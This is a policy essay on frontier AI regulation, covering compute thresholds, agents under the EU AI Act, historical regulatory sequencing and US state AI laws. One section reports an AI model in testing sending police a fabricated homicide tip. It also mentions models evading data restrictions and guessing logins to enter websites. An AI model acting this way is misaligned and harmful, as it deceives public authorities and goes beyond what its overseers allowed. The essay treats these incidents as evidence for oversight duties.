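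A good estimate for most language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token of training text, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta, for example, trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is almost four times the EU's threshold but well under California's. A version with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fallen below both thresholds.

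Computation has advantages as a measure. A company can calculate it before training starts, so it knows which rules will apply. Officials can compare the company's figure with its electricity use or its bills for rented chips. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold, and a training run of that size is hard to hide from the building's owner. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies from the rules.

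The objection is that the computation used to train a model can be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap base model behind the company's successful reasoning model, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 1.3 × 10²⁴. A model can also become more capable after training, when a company lets it reason for longer or gives it tools.

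The EU's rules partly allow for the limits of a computation threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, a company whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risk, and the Commission can change the threshold. Without such corrections, a computation threshold could itself create a streetlight effect, since lawmakers would be regulating what they can count.

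How much the errors of a computation threshold matter depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. If the company only has to test its model and report the results, the threshold should be low, because testing a harmless model is a fairly small burden and missing a dangerous one could do serious harm. If crossing the threshold meant a ban on release, a low threshold would block many harmless models, so computation is a poor basis for bans, though it is a reasonable way to decide whom to inspect.

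### Agents under the EU AI Act

The amount of computation used to train a model is an especially poor guide to what an agent can do, because two agents built on the same model may have very different powers. One might only search the web, while the other can send money. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system plainly includes them, since it covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. The obligations that apply to an agent therefore depend on the model it uses and the job it does.

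If the model underlying an agent poses systemic risk, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk, including the risk of losing control of the model. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the computation threshold, it can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. From December 2027, an agent sold for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, will have to keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. These requirements won't apply to a restaurant-booking agent built on the same model, though its maker may have to ensure that it tells the people it deals with that it is an AI.

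Applying the same rules to agents and other AI makes some sense. Most chatbots can now use tools, so a legal line between the two would be hard to draw and easy to design around. A hiring decision can also cause the same harm whether an agent or a simpler program makes it.

The Act's high-risk category depends on what the maker intends a system to be used for, and people buy general-purpose agents for whatever tasks arise. Outside that category, the Act has no general rule that an agent must keep a record of its actions or ask permission before doing something it can't undo. Those duties would be fairly easy to check. For example, an inspector could give the agent a task that requires permission and see whether it asks.

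### A false tip to the police

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a small incident that shows how these duties work in practice. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site had given no description.

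Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police, who had not known about it, on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The table compares the tip with the main legal duties.

| Duty | Applies from | What it covers | Did it cover the tip? |
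|---|---|---|---|
| EU labels | August 2, 2026 | AI-generated content; the code requires watermarks only in text over 200 tokens | No |
| California labels | August 2, 2026 | Pictures, video and audio | No |
| California safety framework | January 1, 2026 | Catastrophic risk from models above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| California incident reports | January 1, 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | No |
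| New York incident reports | January 1, 2027 | Almost the same as California's | No |
| EU incident reports | August 2, 2025 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | Whether large developers follow their published standards | Not yet |

Labels would have done little even if they had applied. The tip was about 33 words, or perhaps 45 tokens. With the watermark that raises the share of favored words to 65 percent, a text that short typically scores about 2, well below the usual detection threshold of 4. The police would also have needed a reason to run a detector on it. A sentence in the tip saying an AI wrote it would have worked better, but only if Claude had included it.

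The published framework would not have helped either, because California's law requires it to deal with catastrophes. Outsiders can't even tell whether Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model under that law, since Anthropic has not published how much computation it used to train the model.

Incident-reporting duties don't cover the tip because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. A legislature could extend them to any false report that an AI makes to a public authority, but that would have saved little time. A reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between it and October 7. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the news forward by about six days, to October 1, and California's 15-day limit would not have brought it forward at all. Reporting duties can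 reveal only what a company knows, so they need to be paired with a duty to monitor what its agents do.

An auditor who asked what an agent with a live internet connection could do to strangers would have had a good chance of catching the problem before July. An audit that only checked whether Claude had obeyed its instructions might have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

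The public knows about the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models running commands on an outside server and getting around restrictions on data, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Other companies may be less forthcoming. According to a report in The Verge cited by Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May by guessing login details, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

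A simple technical control would have prevented the tip. After finding it and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built a tool that blocked all of these cases in testing. A law could require companies to block agents under test from submitting anything to real websites without a person's approval. An inspector could check this by looking at the network settings and telling an agent to fill in a dummy form. This would be a substantive duty on agentic risk, and no one would have to decide whether the model was safe to check it.

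It would limit testing, since Anthropic had to move some public evaluations offline and stop running others. It also wouldn't suit agents that customers already use, because people often want them to fill in forms on real websites. For those agents, a law could require approval only for sensitive submissions, such as reports to the police, but someone would have to list which submissions count as sensitive.

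## What earlier technology regulation did after its easy first steps

Defenders of easy duties on AI expect harder ones to follow, and sequencing theory explains how that could happen. Governments have regulated five older problems for decades, long enough to see whether harder duties followed: nuclear arms, reactor safety, water pollution, medicines and toxic air pollution. In the first four, governments began with the part that was easiest to define, check or agree on. With toxic air pollution, the US Congress began with a demanding rule, got very little from it in twenty years, and then switched to an easier one.

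### Nuclear tests and missiles

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but the talks kept stalling over inspections. A test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

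In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which would have required no inspections (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The Soviet government refused and held out for a complete ban. In July 1963, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a limited ban because it would avoid the quarrel over inspections (Arms Control Association). Negotiators then agreed in 12 days to end tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

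Khrushchev himself explained why the negotiators left out underground tests. It is less clear whether a complete ban was feasible. He had earlier been willing to allow some inspections but then withdrew the offer, so the obstacle was partly political.

The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, considers the treaty a public health success but says it made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty may also have weakened the campaign for a complete ban, since fallout frightened the public more than anything else about testing.

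Seismologists have since become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories support it. Yet the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force. The difficulty of checking compliance helped block a complete ban in 1963, but it can't be the main obstacle now.

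In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A satellite could photograph a missile silo but could not count the warheads under the missile's nose cone. The agreement did not limit warheads, although engineers had recently learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target.

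The United States had 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-launched missiles in 1967, and had added none by the time of the talks, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. With one separately aimed warhead each, those 1,710 missiles could strike 1,710 targets. The table gives a rough count for about 1978, based on typical loads. (The older submarine missiles scattered three warheads around a single target, so they count once.)

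| US missiles, about 1978 | Missiles | Separately aimed warheads on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Older types | 664 | 1 | 664 |
| All | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

The number of separately aimed warheads had more than quadrupled without any extra missiles. Some of this growth came before the agreement, because the United States began installing multiple warheads in 1970.

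Warheads were left out partly because of the limits of satellites and partly because American officials had a lead to protect. The talks were delayed from the fall of 1968 to late 1969, and in that time the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes, presented it as an advantage that the agreement did not affect the multiple-warhead program.

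A ban on flight tests might have worked before 1969, because each side could track the other's test missiles. Once the tests had succeeded, only the warheads were left to limit, and they were much harder to count. Delaying a requirement can therefore make compliance harder to check.

The two countries eventually limited warheads in the 1991 START treaty, 19 years after SALT I. The treaty depended on the Soviet Union's new willingness to admit inspectors, who could visit missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried.

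### Large pipes and small valves

Before 1979, American reactor regulators and the nuclear industry concentrated on the worst equipment failures they could identify and underestimated smaller ones. One of the main failures they considered was a break in a huge pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. They thought that if a plant could survive that, they did not need to worry much about lesser failures. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) judged this a major flaw.

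A large break drains the cooling system so quickly that the response has to be automatic, which let engineers treat it purely as an equipment problem. Smaller failures can develop slowly, and their outcome may depend on what people do. Regulators had left control-room operators out of the analysis because they assumed an operator could only help.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor was badly damaged. The President's Commission found that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on. But it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, because so much else had contributed to their confusion.

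Planning for the large break also produced a forecast that was misleading for the small one. During licensing, the utility and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration inside the containment building for weeks. The President's Commission found that in the actual accident, enough hydrogen formed within ten hours to burn or explode, raising the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

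Ordinary failures can matter more than dramatic ones. Suppose a large pipe in a reactor breaks once in 10,000 years, and the automatic equipment then fails one time in 100. Suppose also that a small leak happens once in 100 years, and operators mishandle it one time in 500. Large breaks would then damage the reactor once in a million years, and small leaks once in 50,000, or 20 times as often. Halving the equipment's failure rate would reduce the total risk by about 2 percent, while halving the operators' error rate would reduce it by about 48 percent.

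The reactor rules required expensive backup cooling systems and addressed a serious danger, but a large pipe break was easy to analyze because it was a single, well-defined event that involved only machines. Lawmakers could make a similar mistake with catastrophic risk from AI by requiring elaborate tests for one dramatic scenario, such as help with a biological weapon, and neglecting disasters that begin with a configuration error and a confused employee.

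Regulators already had information about the smaller failures. *Three Mile Island*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies they identified for some time but had not considered most of them important. A large government study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error in 1975. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and escaped damage, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

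After the accident, the NRC required better training and control rooms, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The Kemeny Commission had warned against relying on more rules. It thought meeting the existing regulations took so much effort that people had come to equate compliance with safety.

### Factory pipes and farm fields

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river through a pipe. An inspector can identify the pipe's owner and sample what comes out. But rain washes fertilizer and manure off many fields at once, which makes it hard to tell whose farm the pollution in the river came from. The law deals with this runoff largely through voluntary measures, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encourages with grants to states.

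GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013) surveyed state officials about a representative sample of 191 pollution targets that were more than five years old. The officials reported that 83 percent of the targets had succeeded for pipes and similar sources, but only 20 percent had for runoff. The margin of error was up to 10 points, far too small to explain the gap. EPA estimated that restoring all the waters that runoff had damaged would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and progress.

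States also know less about runoff. GAO's *Water Quality*, testimony from 2000, reported that states had much more of the data they needed to set targets for pipes than for runoff. But the difficulty of tracing runoff explains only part of the law's weakness. An official who can't measure the pollution from one field can still see whether a fence keeps cattle out of a stream. A requirement to fence streams would be fairly easy to check, yet EPA has no direct authority to make landowners comply with one. Likely reasons include the political influence of farmers and the belief that land use is a local matter.

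Congress amended the law to cover runoff in 1987. Some members described the voluntary approach as a starting point, to be changed if it did not significantly improve the water. This resembled sequencing, but the plan set no date for a decision and no consequence for failure. GAO's *Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2012) still named runoff as the leading cause of damage to the nation's waters. In 2013, GAO urged Congress to consider changing the approach, but federal law still relies mainly on voluntary measures.

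Citizens did force states to use one neglected part of the law, which requires them to calculate how much of each pollutant a damaged water body can take. States did little until groups sued EPA in the mid-1990s, and then they produced nearly 50,000 of these calculations, which are the targets GAO studied. But experts who reviewed 25 of them found that 12 gave vague information, or none, about how to meet the target. The lawsuits could only enforce what the law already required, so they could not give EPA a power over farms that Congress had withheld.

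### Medicines

The first major US drug law, in 1906, mainly required accurate labels. An official could check a label by analyzing what was in the bottle, without deciding whether the drug was safe.

In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold the liquid without testing it. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company had described the ingredients accurately. The company broke the law only by calling the product an "elixir," a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol. The same product would have complied with the labeling law if the company had called it a "solution."

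The labeling violation was still useful because it gave inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles. The agency had also been working for a stronger law. Its chief educational officer, Ruth deForest Lamb, organized consumer support for one and wrote a book about dangerous products, according to the FDA. This is close to what sequencing theory predicts, since the early law had created officials with a reason to want a better one. But the bill took five years to get through Congress and passed only after the elixir deaths, according to the FDA's own history. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

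The next major change came in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug prices, exaggerated advertising and the poor evidence that many drugs worked, according to the FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. News then broke that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the US market. The publicity helped pass a law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the FDA more control over drug safety, according to the FDA's *Time Line*.

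Kelsey's refusal is good evidence that an intermediate step can prepare an agency for a harder one. By 1962 the FDA had received about 13,000 new drug applications, according to FDA's *Part III*, so it had experience judging companies' evidence before it had to decide whether drugs worked.

The 1962 law did not closely match the disaster that got it passed. It required proof that drugs were effective, but thalidomide's main problem was that it was dangerous. Kefauver's hearings had already made the case for requiring this proof, so lawmakers had a reform ready when the public demanded one. The reforms that follow a disaster may therefore depend on which proposals people have already prepared.

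### Toxic air pollution

In 1970, Congress told EPA to identify hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to protect health with "an ample margin of safety." This was a strict duty aimed directly at the harm. But EPA could find no safe level of exposure for some chemicals that cause cancer, so the law, read literally, might have required factories to eliminate them.

In twenty years, EPA listed eight pollutants and regulated seven. EPA's *Residual Risk Report to Congress* (1999) attributes this slow pace to the amount of data required, disagreements over how to assess health effects, very short deadlines, and the agency's understanding that it could consider only health when setting limits. The deadlines began when EPA listed a pollutant, so they probably discouraged listing.

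Congress changed the method in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants and told EPA to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. In an industry with at least 30 existing plants, for example, the limit for large plants had to be at least as strict as the average of the best 12 percent. EPA could calculate that average from emissions measurements, without settling how dangerous each chemical was. Congress left the harder question of risk for later. Within eight years of setting such a limit, EPA had to review the remaining risk and tighten the limit if necessary. It also had to check at least every eight years whether better technology was available.

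For chemicals that cause cancer, EPA generally requires action if the person most exposed faces a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million. At 1 in a million or less, it requires none. Between those levels, it considers costs and what is technically possible.

The new method was much more productive. EPA's *Fact Sheet* estimates that the method removed 1.5 million tons a year of these pollutants from factories and other fixed sources between 1990 and 2012. It was also slow. EPA issued its 96 rules for large plants four years behind schedule, according to GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006). Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reported that the 1990 law had given EPA 453 tasks. EPA had completed 12 on time and 202 late, another 89 were overdue, and the rest were not due yet. It had met 4 percent of the deadlines that had passed and completed 71 percent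 of the tasks that had come due.

Lawsuits were a large part of the reason. Senior EPA officials told GAO that people who sued over missed deadlines largely set the program's agenda. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) shows that the pattern continued. In November 2021, reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 industries. EPA had started work on 28 of them, 25 because of court orders, legal settlements or the inspector general's recommendations.

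Those figures overstate how poorly the program followed up its easy first step. Of the 93 overdue reviews, 79 were repeat checks for better technology. Only 14 of the 119 industries that needed a first review of the remaining health risk were overdue for one. EPA had therefore completed most of the risk reviews that were due, which were the hard second step, although a review doesn't always lead to a stricter limit. A judge can decide much more easily whether an agency has missed a deadline than whether it has provided an ample margin of safety.

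The easier method also had a weakness, because a total in tons doesn't reflect how toxic the emissions are. In 2006, GAO found that EPA had no reliable data on how much its rules had reduced health risks. EPA had also made much less progress with small businesses and vehicles, which together accounted for most of the emissions. EPA officials replied that large plants had posed the greatest risks.

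Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical devices, shows what can go wrong with a single review. EPA reviewed the remaining risk from commercial sterilizers in 2006. Ten years later, a new assessment put the gas's cancer risk about 60 times higher. For someone living near a sterilizer, for example, an estimated risk of 5 in a million would become 300 in a million, three times the level at which EPA generally requires action. EPA carried out a second risk review and issued stricter limits in 2024, expecting them to cut sterilizers' emissions by 90 percent.

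Vargas (2026), in *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*, explains why those limits may not last. In March 2026, EPA proposed to withdraw several of them, arguing partly that the law allows only one risk review for each industry. If the courts agreed, EPA could not carry out a second review even after a discovery like the one in 2016. The agency estimated that the changes would add 7.8 tons of ethylene oxide a year, which is about 0.0005 percent of the 1.5 million tons and so would be easy to miss if the program were judged by weight.

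Deadlines also don't prevent a later government from reversing a policy. Lipton and Joselow (2026) reported in October, in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, that President Trump had exempted 202 facilities from clean-air rules that were about to take effect. They found that the chemical industry had been losing its fight against stricter limits before Trump returned to office.

The 1990 law dealt separately with sudden, catastrophic releases of chemicals. A leak from a plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and another in West Virginia had injured hundreds the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) says these accidents prompted Congress to act. Plants with large quantities of the most dangerous substances must now assess a worst-case release, take steps to prevent accidents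 and prepare an emergency response. Lawsuits and deadlines moved the rules on everyday pollution forward, but the rules on catastrophic releases followed major accidents.

### What moved the harder duties forward

The table separates the harder duties that each first step left out.

| Harder duty | When it arrived | Disaster beforehand? | Legal deadline? | Could officials check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
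| No underground nuclear tests | Treaty in 1996, not in force | No | No | Poorly in 1963, much better now |
| Limits on warheads | 1991 | No | No | Only with inspectors on site |
| Preparing for small reactor failures | After 1979 | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Binding federal limits on farm runoff | Not yet | No | No | Runoff poorly, farming practices fairly easily |
| Proof that drugs are safe | 1938 | Yes | No | Yes, from companies' tests |
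| Proof that drugs work | 1962 | Yes, mainly abroad | No | Yes, from clinical trials |
| Reviews of remaining risk from toxic air pollution | Mostly by 2021 | No | Yes | Yes, though the risk itself is uncertain |

Three of the six duties that have been adopted in some form followed disasters, but a disaster doesn't guarantee a law. In August 2014, toxic algae that fed largely on farm runoff left about 400,000 people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. Congress still did not impose binding limits on runoff. The successful drug reforms built on a bill or hearings that predated the disaster, and the reactor reforms were based on problems that engineers had already identified.

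A legal deadline worked only for toxic air pollution, where citizens could enforce it in court and EPA had the power to limit emissions after completing a review. The duty to calculate pollution targets for rivers also led to successful lawsuits, but many of the resulting documents achieved little because EPA had no power over farms. A promise to reconsider a law later is even weaker, as the 1987 amendment on runoff shows.

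Having a capable agency helped less consistently. The FDA's experience allowed it to block thalidomide, but the NRC had plenty of expertise and applied it to the wrong failures. EPA's toxic air program was short of money, and its share of the agency's clean-air funding fell from 18 or 19 percent in the early 2000s to 12 percent in 2005. It still kept producing rules because courts ordered it to.

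Better measurement had little effect by itself. Improvements in seismology have not brought the complete test ban into force, and the 1975 study of reactor risks did not change the NRC's priorities enough to prevent the accident four years later. Officials could have checked fences along streams as easily in 1972 as today. Better checking looks essential only for warheads, where it came from a political decision to admit inspectors. In most of these cases, difficulty of observation explains the choice of the first step better than it explains the long wait for the second.

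These five cases were chosen rather than drawn at random, and most come from one country. They are well documented partly because something went wrong, and they leave out problems for which an easy first rule was enough, as well as strict rules that worked from the beginning. Counting generously, three of the five (reactors, medicines and toxic air pollution) moved on to the harder duty in full. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The cases can show that a harder duty sometimes follows an easy one, and by what route, but not how often to expect the same from US laws on frontier AI.

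### When the first disaster could be very large

A country that tightens its laws only after a disaster has to suffer the first one. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor but caused no confirmed deaths. The United States was still able to learn from both.

Suppose that nine in ten AI disasters would kill 100 people and one in ten would kill a million, and that lawmakers would prevent all further disasters after the first. The first disaster would kill 100,090 people on average (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000). If every disaster killed 100 people, waiting would lead to 100 deaths, about a thousandth as many. Yet nine times out of ten, the two situations would look the same afterward, with a small disaster followed by a good law. A history of learning from small disasters is therefore weak evidence that waiting is safe when a large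 one is possible.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that lawmakers respond to every small disaster with an adequate law. If they did so only half the time, the chance that a large disaster would come before the law would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Small incidents help only if somebody recognizes the cause they share with larger ones, which did not happen after the valve stuck in Ohio.

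The toxic air program offers a way to impose a harder duty without waiting for deaths. A legislature could adopt a feasible standard for AI companies now, set a date for an agency to review the remaining danger, give the agency power to act on what it finds, and let citizens sue if it misses the date. The ethylene oxide case suggests that the agency should repeat its reviews, because later evidence can show that the first one badly underestimated a risk. But the deadline would have to be much shorter than eight years if AI continues to advance at close to its present speed, and a later government could still repeal the law.

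Americans also learned from disasters in other countries, with much less harm to themselves. Thalidomide did most of its damage in Europe while Kelsey was refusing to approve it, and the Bhopal gas leak led to rules for American chemical plants. The harm was mostly limited to the places where the drug was sold or the plant stood. A dangerous AI model can be copied around the world within hours, so a country may not be able to learn from the first disaster without being harmed by it.

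## Whether modest AI laws lead to stronger ones or replace them

Defenders of easy duties expect a modest AI law to make a stronger one easier to pass. Critics expect it to crowd out the stronger law by using up the support or effort that law would need. US state legislation on frontier models is the closest test, because legislatures in three states passed four bills on the same danger within two years. So far, the bills that became law have mostly restored duties from an earlier, vetoed bill.

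### What survived from the vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed several substantive duties as well as disclosure duties. The three laws that followed are narrower. DLA Piper (2026) calls them very similar in scope and substance apart from Illinois's audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

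| | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (in force January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety plan, with redactions | Safety framework and reports on new models | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
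| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training began | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

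None of the four bills gives an injured person a new right to sue the developer. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

Audits are the main duty from SB 1047 to have been revived, though in a weaker form and with a later start. SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026 and checked compliance with the bill's safety requirements, including the ban on dangerous releases. Illinois's will start in 2028, cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and check companies against their own standards. Illinois's requirement to have a safety framework also seems to start late, since the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists it with the audits in the second of two sets of duties to take effect.

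Nobody has brought back the shutdown requirement. Developers would have had to be able to stop every copy of a model under their control, which an inspector could have checked fairly easily by asking for a drill. The streetlight effect therefore doesn't explain why the requirement is absent. It better explains why there is no ban on dangerous releases, because a regulator would have struggled to show that a risk was unreasonable.

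Fines have also stayed far below what SB 1047 proposed. Under that bill, a developer that spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation that hurt somebody. The fine for the same violation would be at most $1 million under any of the three laws.

The later laws include some requirements that SB 1047 did not. Illinois, like California, will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In Illinois, the summaries will go to the emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This requirement matters if companies keep their most powerful models for their own use, but it is another disclosure duty.

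Illinois's law also blocks some routes to stricter rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it reserves AI regulation to the state, so a city there could not pass its own version of New York City's law on bias audits.

Whether duties are growing depends on the starting point. No state had rules for frontier developers in 2024, so each new statute adds something to the law as it stood then. California's legislature passed a stronger bill that year, which Newsom vetoed, and states have since enacted its publishing and incident-reporting requirements and part of its audit requirements. Comparing the new statutes with that bill is the better test of whether lawmakers are moving on to harder duties, but it does not show that modest laws held them back, because the veto came before any of them became law.

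SB 53 and the RAISE Act may have helped Illinois pass its law. Its lawmakers could copy tested definitions and argue about one new requirement instead of a whole statute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result. But AI models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, which would have strengthened the case for audits anyway. Three laws in a row could mean that the early ones made the later ones possible, or that growing concern produced all of them.

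The next steps in California and New York may be more informative, because both states already have a modest law. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with frontier developers. She adds that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wants to build on the RAISE Act, which Hochul had insisted on weakening. Either would be a better example of a modest law leading to a stronger one than Illinois, which had no earlier frontier law.

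### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could end this sequence by pre-empting state AI laws, that is, overriding them with federal law. It had not done so as of early December 2026, so the three frontier laws stand. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

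The Trump administration then tried other means, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws alone.

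Colorado shows that a state may retreat from an AI law before a court rules on it. Its 2024 law dealt with discrimination by automated systems. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, the governor signed a replacement based on notices in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Colorado went from a fairly strict law to a mostly informational one, the opposite of what sequencing predicts. The European Union also retreated on similar uses of AI, but it postponed its requirements instead of replacing them. The lawsuits may not fully explain Colorado's change, since the legislature had already amended the law once.

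The leading federal bill could strengthen regulation of frontier models. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft turned the states' minimum standard into a maximum set by Congress.

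The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, it would have gone well beyond any state law:

- Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of their compliance, and could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasted. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million.
- The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough.
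- If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

An outside body would thus judge the precautions themselves, not only whether a company had followed its own framework. But the bill's standard may be looser than it sounds. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $500 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $100 billion.

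In return, the July version barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this ban targeted. The trade would be good for safety if the federal government enforced its rules and kept them up to date. If it did neither, states would have lost the power to fill the gap, though their attorneys general could still have helped enforce the federal law.

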